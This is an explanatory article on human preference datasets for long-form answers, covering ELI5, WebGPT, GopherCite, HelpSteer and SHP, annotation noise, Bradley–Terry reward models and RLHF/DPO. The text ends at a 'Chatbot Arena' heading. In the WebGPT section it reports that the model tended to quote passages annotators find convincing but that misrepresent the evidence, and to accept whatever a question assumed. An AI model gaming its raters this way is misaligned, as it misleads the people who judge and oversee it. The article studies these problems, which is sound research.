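# Human preference datasets for long-form answers: collection, annotation noise and reward model training

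## Long-form questions, preference pairs and reward models

A human preference dataset is a collection of questions, each with two answers and a label showing which one a person preferred. AI developers use these datasets to train language models, usually by first training a separate reward model, which learns from the labels to give any answer a single score. The method matters most when answers can't be checked automatically. A computer can check arithmetic or run a program against tests, but there is no such test for whether an explanation of inflation is good.

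Two people labeling the same pair of long answers often choose differently. Sometimes this is because one of them hurried or didn't know the subject, and sometimes because both read carefully but wanted different things from an answer. Much of the research on preference data is about telling these cases apart and limiting the damage that careless labels do to the models trained on them.

### Long-form questions and ELI5

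A long-form question needs an explanation of several sentences, whereas "What is the capital of France?" needs one word. An example is "Why do stale Oreos go soft when stale bread goes hard?" A useful answer has to explain that food gains or loses water depending on how moist it is compared with the air, and then apply this to both foods. The Oreo is drier than the air and takes up water, while the loaf is moister and dries out.

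*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) defines a long-form question as one where the asker needs a single, well-defined piece of understanding, grounded in facts or concepts, that takes several sentences of exposition or reasoning to supply. Length alone would be a poor criterion, because people can answer most questions at almost any length. The definition excludes bundles of loosely related questions, questions that a single fact or a yes or no would settle, and requests for code or poems. It also excludes requests for personal advice, opinions and recommendations, which makes it stricter than everyday usage, since people often ask chatbots for advice.

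Most of the early long-form questions used in research came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, whose users ask for explanations that a small child could follow. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, used the forum to build the first large dataset of such questions. They took threads posted up to July 2018 and kept a question only if both it and at least one of its answers had a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of two or more. That left about 272,000 questions, usually quoted as 270,000. They used the highest-voted answer to each question as the reference answer. Answers average 130 words, against about three in SQuAD, a standard dataset of factual questions from the same period. Roughly 45% of the questions open with "why".

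ELI5 then became the default source of long-form questions. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on evaluating long answers as centred on it. OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a language model to search the web before answering, took 98% of the questions for its answer comparisons from ELI5 (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). Researchers still use the dataset, and the experiments in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) drew more than 11,000 questions from it for training and testing.

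Many validation questions in the ELI5 dataset are paraphrases of training questions, so a model could do well on them by recalling answers from training. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reports that human annotators compared 300 validation questions with similar training questions and found a paraphrase for at least 81%.

In 2019, crowdworkers preferred the Reddit reference answer in at least 85.5% of comparisons with each model that Fan and colleagues trained. But two years later, people preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

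### Why word overlap cannot score a long answer

An easy way to grade a machine's answer is to count how many words it shares with a reference answer. Researchers already had a family of such measures, ROUGE, from work on automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

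Krishna and colleagues built a system that reached the top of the public ELI5 leaderboard, then examined how meaningful its score was. They ran two baselines that don't try to answer the question. One copies the question five times, and the other returns a random answer from the training data, written for an unrelated question. The ROUGE-L scores on the validation questions were as follows.

| What the "answer" was | ROUGE-L |
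|---|---|
| RAG, a system that retrieves documents and then writes | 16.1 |
| A random answer to a different question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another system of that kind | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The leaderboard-topping system | 24.4 |

On the separate test questions, the copied question still beat RAG (16.9 to 14.1) but fell slightly short of BART + DPR at 17.4. That result does little to restore confidence in ROUGE-L. The bottom rows are stronger evidence against it than the tricks, because the machine scores higher than the humans there. When Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers the system's answer beside the longest human one, 68% of the judgements favoured the human and 14% the machine, with the rest ties. Volunteers reported that both answers were often fluent but one eventually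 wandered off the topic, which ROUGE-L does not detect.

A good answer to a long-form question can share few words with the reference, because such questions have many good answers. An answer to "What causes traffic?" could describe bottlenecks, describe drivers braking in sequence, or use an analogy with water in a pipe, and these answers may have few words in common beyond "traffic" and "cars". In ELI5, 63% of the questions had at least one further answer that passed the voting threshold, so the reference is often one of several good answers. A wrong answer can also have high overlap with the reference, since a sentence and its negation share nearly every word.

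Xu and colleagues later measured how often ROUGE picked the same answer as a human judge. Across five sets of comparisons, it did so between 43% and 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. BERTScore and BLEURT, which use language models to compare meaning rather than wording, did only slightly better, at 42% to 62%. Both still compare each answer with a human-written reference, so a good answer that takes a different approach still scores poorly.

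The conclusion about ROUGE doesn't depend on the systems in these experiments, which are long obsolete, because copying a question five times doesn't require a model.

### The preference pair

Without a usable answer key, someone has to read and judge the answers. Researchers could ask an annotator (a person who compares or rates answers) for a mark out of ten, but marks depend on how strict each annotator is. Asking which of two answers is better avoids that problem. In a 2026 lecture, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, gives another reason to use comparisons: people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

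A developer can pay people to write good answers and train a model to imitate them, but Nakano and colleagues argue that imitation alone doesn't directly optimize the quality of answers and is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it imitates. Training on comparisons can in principle reward an answer that none of the annotators could have written, if they recognize it as better.

Comparing two answers is easier than writing one, but it is still not easy. The volunteers in *Hurdles to Progress* spent about two minutes on each pair, and many knew little about the technical subjects covered.

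The following pair comes from the study by Xu and colleagues, who hired people with degrees in the relevant fields as judges. The answers are summarized.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Why do people lose hair on top of the head and keep it at the sides? |
| Answer A | Hair follicles on top are more sensitive to a hormone, dihydrotestosterone (DHT). Hair at the sides and back also gets less exposure to the sun and other outside influences. |
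| Answer B | The matter seems unsettled. One recent hypothesis is that growth of the skull and muscles during puberty tightens a band of tissue over the top of the head, with DHT also playing a part. |
| Label | A preferred |

A 2022 version of GPT-3 wrote answer A, and a Reddit user wrote answer B. The expert chose A because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, while B relied on a single theory that might not be accurate. The expert also noted that both answers missed a major cause, genetics. The label "A preferred" therefore means only that this expert judged A better than B, not that A is a good answer. A different expert might have given B credit for admitting that the science is unsettled.

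Textbook pairs are much easier to judge. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who owes a professor a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology, and the other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Hardly anyone would hesitate between the two. The baldness pair is closer to what annotators of long answers face, and the usual training set would omit the expert's reasons and keep only the question, the two texts and the letter A.

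### From choices to scores

A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs the score. The training data consist only of choices between two answers, so developers have to train the model without any labelled scores.

The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

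$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in favour of A raises this to about 73%, a gap of 2 to about 88% and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Training infers scores from people's choices by adjusting the reward model until the labels they gave are as probable as possible under this formula.

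A score means nothing by itself because only the gap between two scores determines the predicted preference. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state that predicted preferences don't change when the scores of all answers to a question are shifted by an amount that depends only on the question. So if a reward model gives 4 to an answer about baldness and 2 to an answer about Oreos, we can't tell from those scores which answer is better written.

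The Bradley–Terry formula also offers an explanation of why people disagree. In the derivation that Zeng and colleagues give, a person perceives each answer's true score plus a random error, then picks the answer that seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Split votes are therefore expected, especially between answers of similar quality. But the model treats all disagreement as random error. If three annotators in ten choose B, it treats their votes the same way whether they skimmed the text or sincerely value brevity over detail.

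The model also ranks all answers on a single scale. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1, so A scores about 2 above C, and the model must predict that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert warns that real preferences can form such cycles when the choice is complex, and that they have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one.

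It is also not obvious why this kind of model should suit language data. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) calls it common and successful in practice, but notes that it originated in the analysis of competitive games. A chess player's rating is based on results against many opponents, whereas an answer in a preference dataset may be compared with only one other answer. Its score therefore has to come largely from what the reward model has learned about other answers to other questions, which is one reason why label errors can affect scores well beyond the pairs that contain them.

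### From scores to a better answering model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to improve the policy, the language model that writes the answers. Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (revised November 2026), recalls that in early 2023 RLHF accounted for most of the interest in post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Post-training now also uses imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference data remain the tool for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the quality of an explanation.

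The classic recipe has three steps, and WebGPT followed it using mostly ELI5 questions:

1. People write or demonstrate good answers, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people searching the web and composing an answer.
2. Models produce pairs of answers to the same question, annotators choose between them, and the developers train a reward model on the choices. WebGPT used around 21,500 comparisons, some of them only for evaluation.
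3. The policy answers fresh questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human reads these answers, so the process can run through far more of them than any group of annotators could.

The third step needs a restraint. The reward model has learned only from the sort of answers that annotators saw, and a policy that chases the score can drift towards strange text on which the score is unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy $\pi$ is trained to maximize, on average,

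$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the first step and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the policy has made far more probable than it was at the start must earn a correspondingly higher score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy that best satisfies this objective implies a score for every answer, $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the question. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

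## Paying people to compare two answers

Reward models and DPO both require many pairs of answers that people have read and labelled, and for long answers those people are usually paid. OpenAI's WebGPT is obsolete as a model, but it is still a useful example of paid collection because Nakano and colleagues described in unusual detail whom they hired, what they asked for and where they relaxed their own procedure.

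### Who compared the answers for WebGPT

The team collected 21,548 comparisons, nearly all of them on ELI5 questions. It first hired freelancers through Upwork, a marketplace for contract work, then collected more data through Surge AI, a company that supplies annotators. Counting both comparisons and written demonstrations, ten people from Upwork produced about a quarter of the data and 46 from Surge AI produced the rest. Most had at least an undergraduate degree.

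New contractors received a video and a detailed instruction document, then did a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. To measure agreement, the researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. Contractors agreed with the researchers, and with each other, a little under three-quarters of the time.

OpenAI paid by the hour, and a comparison took about ten minutes on average. Paying per comparison would reward people for reading less, when the task is to read two long answers closely. Across three surveys, the vast majority of the 41 responses described the work as enjoyable and fairly paid, though a significant minority called it repetitive. The surveys went only to people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so they excluded anyone who disliked the work and left before then.

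The five most active contractors produced about half of the data. If they did the same share of the comparisons, each judged more than 2,000 pairs, which is about 360 hours of work. A small group gets practice and is easy to supervise, but a reward model trained on these labels largely learned what five people considered a good explanation.

### The seven steps of a comparison

WebGPT's answers came with references, which were passages the model had quoted from web pages while searching. Contractors compared two such answers as follows:

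1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer. A flag ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on separate points, including unsupported information, irrelevant information and coherence.
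7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

The comparisons in the last two steps used a five-point scale: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". For the overall rating, the instructions encouraged contractors to use their own judgement but gave a rough order of priority. Whether an answer contained unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether it dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence and correct citation. Irrelevant material mattered least, unless there was an extreme amount of it.

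For most of the project, contractors had to complete the full procedure only 10% of the time. Otherwise, they could skip everything except the overall rating. Towards the end, the team made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory every time, and dropped the question flags because it felt contractors were overusing them. Contractors may therefore have checked many of the answers less systematically than the seven steps suggest, although an average of ten minutes gave them time to read carefully.

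The team used only the overall rating for training and merged "much better" with "better". It also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve the model's accuracy. The detailed steps may still have improved the labels by making people look at each claim before choosing. The public version of the dataset has 19,578 comparisons, each with the question, the quoted passages, the two answers and a score for the strength of the preference. It leaves out the claim-by-claim marks, so later users can't see which claim decided a comparison.

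### Supported is not the same as true

WebGPT's contractors judged whether an answer's claims were *supported*, meaning that a reliable reference backed them up or that they were common knowledge. They did not have to determine whether the claims were true. Nakano and colleagues argue that the truth of an arbitrary claim is very hard to assess, because the claim may be technical, subjective or vague. Comparing a claim with a passage on the screen is much easier. It is also easier to write unambiguous rules for this comparison, which makes different people's labels more consistent.

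The drawback is that a reference can be wrong. A contractor's demonstration answer about offensive words repeated a claim from Dictionary.com that a certain racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries". That would be tens of thousands of years, which can't be right. But an annotator who trusted Dictionary.com could properly mark the claim as supported, because the reference contains the same words.

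Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that training on such labels also rewards a model for quoting whatever passages annotators will find convincing, even if those passages don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. Even careful annotators can't easily catch it, because they don't see the evidence the model left out. One remedy Nakano and colleagues suggest is debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

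### GopherCite and the choice of annotators

DeepMind took a similar approach with GopherCite, a model that answers a question and backs its answer with a word-for-word quotation (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Annotators chose which of two answers they preferred and made two yes-or-no judgements about each. An answer was *plausible* if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and *supported* if the quotation was enough to convince the annotator that the whole answer was true. Annotators were told to prefer an answer that met both conditions to one that did not. Otherwise they used their own judgement, with advice to favour answers that were helpful, fluent and quick to read. They could declare a tie, and they had to give a reason of at least seven words.

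GopherCite's annotators had less information than WebGPT's. They were not allowed to do outside searches, had to assume that Wikipedia was always correct, and saw the title of the quoted page but not its address. They could use personal knowledge to reject an answer but not to support one, and had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false.

Raters could be lenient about what counted as "supported". To the ELI5 question "What makes Swiss watches so sought after?", GopherCite answered that they cover the entire price range, from entry-level models to luxury timepieces. Its quotation, from a page titled "FH" (apparently the Swiss watch industry's own federation), backs up the claim about the price range but not the claim that this is why people want the watches. Raters still judged the answer both plausible and supported.

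Menick and colleagues chose annotators whose judgments matched their own. They recruited people in the UK who had a degree and spoke English as their first language. In the first round, 100 of them judged 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already rated. The 24 who met the threshold of 85% agreement with the researchers, excluding ties, on plausibility, support and overall preference joined a pool of "super raters". Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the human labels used for training.

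A test like this removes people who are careless or have misunderstood the task. It also removes careful people whose taste differs from the researchers', and the researchers can't tell the two groups apart from a score on 20 pairs. High agreement among the remaining annotators is partly a result of how the researchers selected them.

Everyone who joined a new GopherCite experiment also judged four easy examples. These had clear right answers, so mistakes pointed to inattention rather than a difference in taste. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who got more than one wrong, about 15% of people.

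The reward model's training data included 5,338 comparisons on ELI5 questions and 17,954 on Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly short factual questions. Unlike WebGPT's team, Menick and colleagues trained their reward model on the "plausible" and "supported" labels as well as the preferences.

### From dozens of annotators to thousands

NVIDIA has since published preference datasets built with a much larger workforce and a different approach to checking facts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people independently label most pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They removed the "equally good" option because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences. Annotators could rate either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or choose "neither response is valid".

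For each pair of answers, the team averaged the three labels closest to one another, but dropped the pair if those labels spanned more than two points. Suppose four people give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive numbers the second. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the team would drop the pair.

This filtering makes the data look much more reliable. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The version used here penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It was 0.49 for the raw labels, 0.84 after the filtering, and 0.88 once the team also removed pairs whose average was a tie. Most of the improvement therefore came from discarding disagreement, whether careless or considered, after people had labeled the data.

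*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the next dataset, which used the same scale and much the same filtering on 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. The data-labelling company Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and programming questions, and the language-services company Translated managed those for languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for programming questions and fluency for the other languages. If each pair had three to five labels, the average annotator judged only about 20 to 30 pairs.

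A HelpSteer3 annotator had a lot to write. The guidelines asked for:

- scores from 1 to 5 for each answer on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness
- an explanation of each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words
- a preference between the two answers, with a reason of 10 to 50 words.

The guidelines told annotators to base their preference mainly on overall helpfulness, then on correctness, then on clarity. Annotators could usually consider length and complexity only to break ties. The guidelines also told them to weigh errors by importance instead of counting them. For example, if the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England with the right date and city.

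HelpSteer3's annotators judged whether answers were true, and the guidelines encouraged them to check with a search engine. GopherCite had forbidden this, and WebGPT had avoided requiring it. The change makes sense for ordinary chatbot answers, which often have no references, but it brings back the difficulty that Nakano and colleagues wanted to avoid. HelpSteer3 also left out questions asking for medical, legal or financial advice, so it offers little guidance on these subjects, where a wrong answer can do real harm.

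The choice of company may also have affected how strong a preference annotators recorded. Scale AI's annotators mostly chose "better", while Translated's labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained annotators to be more or less decisive, or that the questions in other languages were easier, so the answers differed less.

Teams still disagree about how many people should share the work. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle private information, used 599 people from the recruitment site Prolific and limited each to six samples. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) used the same three people throughout, chosen in a pilot study for the quality and self-consistency of their work. A limit of six samples prevents any one person's taste from dominating, but it also gives each person little practice.

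### What 20,000 comparisons cost

At ten minutes each, 20,000 comparisons take about 3,333 hours, or roughly a year and eight months of full-time work for one person. Having three people label every pair, the minimum HelpSteer3 aimed for, raises the total to 10,000 hours, or about five years.

In recent academic work, *PlaylistEval* (2026) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk an average of $8.23 an hour to compare answers to questions about long videos, and *Re-Centering Humans* paid about $18 an hour. At these rates, labelling 20,000 pairs once would cost between $27,000 and $60,000 in wages, and labelling them three times between $82,000 and $180,000. Platform fees and the researchers' time would be extra, and specialists would probably cost more.

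Ten minutes per pair is still realistic for careful work. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) paid people about €15 an hour to compare pieces of code and give their reasons, and planned for six pairs an hour. The median time in *PlaylistEval* was 7 to 11 minutes, even though software had already found the key moments in each video and underlined the differences between the answers.

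Other projects work much faster. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair. Two answers of average length in HelpSteer3 total more than 500 words, which take about two minutes just to read. Ten seconds may be enough to reject an obviously broken answer, but not to compare two competent explanations.

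*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates the annotators' labour at $1.30 to $1.55 per pair, based on the costs of an earlier project. If each pair took ten minutes, the pay would be only $8 to $9 an hour, so the estimate probably suits quicker tasks than WebGPT's. In the same paper, one language model wrote the conversations and another labelled them, for a total of one to two cents per pair, or $200 to $400 for 20,000 pairs.

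### When annotators ask a chatbot

Annotators can also have a chatbot choose for them at almost no cost, and the buyer may then pay human wages for a chatbot's judgment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* banned annotators from using chatbots, and both of its suppliers took measures to prevent it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Both figures are for written responses, and the share of people who let a chatbot choose between two answers could be higher or lower.

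Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of OpenAI contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users' messages. They read the message, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and criticize a set of replies. Writing the summary first makes them decide what the request means before they judge the replies. In a second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reports that some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, and that contractors have been fired for using AI.

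The internal rules described there bar reviewers from using AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast, and judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, a company that supplies some of these contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. But contractors who write in a similar style or work quickly could also come under suspicion, and because they aren't told the reason, they have little chance to defend themselves.

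Most of these signs are in the text that contractors write. A bare choice between A and B has no wording to inspect, so written reasons like those in HelpSteer3 also help with detection. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works on the choices alone. The buyer has a language model label the same pairs, then examines the pairs where the model chose A separately from those where it chose B. Within each group, two people who read the answers should still tend to agree on where the model was wrong. Someone who copied the model gives the same label throughout the group, so their choices add no information. The method needs several people to label the same pairs, and it would presumably work less well against annotators who use a chatbot whose choices differ from those of the buyer's model.

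*PrivacyAlign* let annotators see a machine's comparison of the two answers only after they had recorded their own labels, preference and reasons. The comparison helps them with long answers without influencing their first judgement.

One contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sabotage the training by either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Someone like that could pass a paid trial by working honestly for a few hours. The buyer could notice the sabotage by collecting extra labels on the same pairs, but this would increase the work from 3,333 hours to 10,000.

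## Inferring preferences from votes

Millions of people judge answers online for free. Reddit readers vote comments up or down, and visitors to chatbot comparison sites choose between two models' answers to a question they have just asked. Researchers have built preference datasets from both kinds of vote, and some are far larger than any labeled by paid annotators. These labels need more interpretation because nobody trained the voters or told them what to look for, and a forum voter may have read only one of the two comments being compared.

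### How SHP turns scores into labels

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, has 385,563 pairs of human-written answers from 18 Reddit forums. AskEngineers supplies the most pairs (62,888), and Explain Like I'm Five supplies 21,676. The team chose large forums where people ask questions, value helpful replies and don't rely entirely on personal experience. It applied the last criterion loosely, since SHP includes Change My View, where people argue about opinions, and AskScienceFiction, where they discuss fictional worlds.

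A Reddit comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Always preferring the higher score would favour comments that appeared early, because more people see them. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the *later* comment had the higher score. Suppose one answer appears at 9 a.m. and reaches 50 points, and another appears at noon and reaches 80. The noon answer had less time to collect votes but still scored higher, so the team would label it "preferred". If the scores were reversed, the morning answer's lead might come only from its three extra hours, so the team would leave the pair out. The original ELI5 dataset has scores but no posting times, so this method can't be used on it.

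Pairs also had to meet these conditions:

- The post is text rather than a link, dates from before 2023, has a score of at least 10, has no edits and is not marked as adult content.
- Both comments reply directly to the post and have a score of at least 2.
- No moderator or deleted user wrote the post or either comment, and the person who asked the question wrote neither comment.

The dataset card that documents SHP contradicts itself about which comment must come first. In the introduction, the preferred comment comes later, but the list of selection rules requires it to come "no later than" the other. The introduction is right, since the data field for the number of seconds from the rejected comment to the preferred one is never negative. The list apparently has the two comments swapped.

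An example from AskCulinary, with times and scores given in DagsHub's copy of the card, fits this reading. A user asked for the best way to take apart ten pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds. One comment, posted at 16:48:30 UTC on 13 November 2021, scored 166. Another, posted two seconds later, scored 340, about 2.05 times as much, and SHP labels it as preferred. The rule as worded in the list would have excluded this pair.

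The two comments were posted two seconds apart, so neither had a real head start and the time rule matters little here. The preferred comment suggests soaking the fruit in Pectinex, an enzyme product. The other explains that raspberry stains on a dress will fade within weeks, which doesn't help with the seeds, but it still received 165 more upvotes than downvotes. The label is right, but a comment can evidently score well without answering the question.

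Under the time rule, the first comment in a thread can almost never be the preferred one, however good it is, because every other comment came later. Popular threads can also dominate the data. SHP draws on up to 50 comments per post, which could yield 1,225 pairs, with each comment appearing in 49 of them. If voters misjudged one comment, the mistake recurs in many pairs, so SHP's 385,563 pairs provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate comparisons would.

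### Extending the method to Stack Exchange

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, also from 2023, applies the same method to more of Reddit and to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It has 4.8 million pairs from 129 subject areas, about twelve times as many as SHP. Jahan and colleagues later filtered existing datasets of this kind to create LFQA-HP-1M, which has 1.3 million pairs.

Stack Exchange has stricter moderation than Reddit, so the team relaxed some of the rules for it. A question needs a score of only 5, can have more than 50 answers, and can have been edited as long as the edits came before the answers. An answer can have any nonzero score, including a negative one. The team considers negative scores useful because on Stack Exchange they are more likely to reflect mistakes than abuse.

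Some labels in *SHP-2* depend on very few votes. In one example, an academic asks how to respond to an author who wants to know whether the academic reviewed their paper. One answer has a score of 2, and another, posted nearly six and a half hours later, has a score of 5. The ratio of 2.5 is higher than in the raspberry example, but the difference is only three votes. If two readers had upvoted the earlier answer instead of the later one, the pair would not have qualified.

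### What an upvote leaves out

An upvote shows that a reader liked a comment, which is weak evidence that the comment is true. The Stanford team warns that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources, except in AskHistorians, where moderators expect them. Few voters are likely to have checked the winning raspberry comment, which describes Pectinex as an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, when it mainly breaks down pectin.

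Votes also influence one another, so a score of 340 doesn't mean that 340 people independently came to the same view. Reddit displays each comment's score, and the card cites research by Muchnik and colleagues (2013) on herding, the tendency of high scores to attract more upvotes. A comment that happens to get a few early upvotes can end up with a higher score than an equally good one. The time rule doesn't correct for this, because it can also happen to a comment posted later. The Stanford team cautions that models trained on SHP may not predict what people would choose if they couldn't see the score.

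The voters also don't represent the wider public. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. No demographic figures exist for the individual forums, so nobody can reweight the votes to compensate.

### Training on upvotes alone

People wrote all the answers in SHP, but a reward model usually has to score answers from language models. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tested how well training on forum votes prepares a reward model to do this. They took about 905,000 questions from Stack Exchange, with an average of 3.4 answers each, and trained a small reward model to give higher scores to answers with more upvotes. They didn't filter by posting time as SHP does, so their results may understate how well more carefully selected votes would work.

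Instead of the Bradley–Terry formula, they trained the model to minimize

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda - (r_A - r_B)\bigr)$$

where $r_A$ is the score of the answer with more votes, $r_B$ is the score of the other, and $\lambda$ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. This penalty falls to zero once A leads by at least $\lambda$. An answer with ten times as many votes has to score 1 point higher, and an answer with twice as many only 0.3 higher.

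The test consisted of 500 difficult questions, such as how oil affects marine life. Several models answered them, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and the much smaller Vicuna, sometimes using web searches. At least three paid annotators judged each pair of answers, and the researchers counted how often the reward model's choice matched the majority's choice. The model trained only on upvotes matched it for 38.3% of pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

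Noisy labels alone can't explain agreement below 50%, because random errors would pull it towards 50%. The model consistently favoured the wrong answers, and reversing every choice would have given about 62% agreement. When it ranked seven answers to each question, it placed those from text-davinci-003, an older model, highest on average and GPT-4's second lowest. Rosset and colleagues suggest three causes: language models write in a different style from forum users, upvotes are noisy, and Stack Exchange has few truly irrelevant answers to learn from.

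They then added pairs in which one answer ought to be better according to a stated principle:

- Relevance: the rejected answer is one that people wrote for a related but different question. The researchers favoured popular answers when choosing these, so that the model couldn't pick out the wrong answer by its length or poor style.
- Grounding: ChatGPT answers the same question with and without passages from a web search, and the answer that uses the passages should win. In a second version, ChatGPT writes one answer from relevant passages and another using only irrelevant ones.
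- Truthfulness: ChatGPT breaks a good answer into separate claims, makes each one false but believable, and joins them into a fluent answer, which should lose.
- Thoroughness: ChatGPT combines the two answers with the most upvotes, and the result should beat the lower-voted answers. The researchers removed cases where ChatGPT had merely pasted the two together.

Annotators checked samples of these pairs, and the researchers dropped any type in which the intended winner won less than 70% of the time. ChatGPT's search-based answers beat the deliberately falsified versions in only 74.5% of comparisons. They beat answers written without search results in only 57.4%, so that comparison failed the test. Pairs that matched ChatGPT's search-based answers against the lowest-voted human answers or against answers to other questions passed.

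Adding the relevance pairs alone lowered agreement with the annotators to 34.2%. Adding the grounding pairs raised it to 56.5%, further pairs for truthfulness and irrelevant passages raised it to 65.9%, and thoroughness raised it to 66.8%. On the same answers, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 65.4% of the time and scored 8.9% of pairs as ties, so the small model's 1.4-point lead is too slight to mean much.

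It isn't clear how far the model learned the principles. The largest gain came when machine-written answers were first added to the training data, often paired with a poor human answer and labeled the better one. The model may only have stopped giving lower scores to answers that sound like a chatbot. The next gain, of about nine points, is better evidence that it learned something about content, because both answers in many of those pairs contained ChatGPT's writing.

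The improvement was also much smaller on WebGPT's comparisons, where agreement with the human labels rose from 51.1% with upvotes alone to 58.1% with all the added pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 56.7%.

Annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the top-voted human answer 57% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn only a limited amount from a dataset of forum answers about choosing between two good machine-written answers.

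### Chatbot Arena

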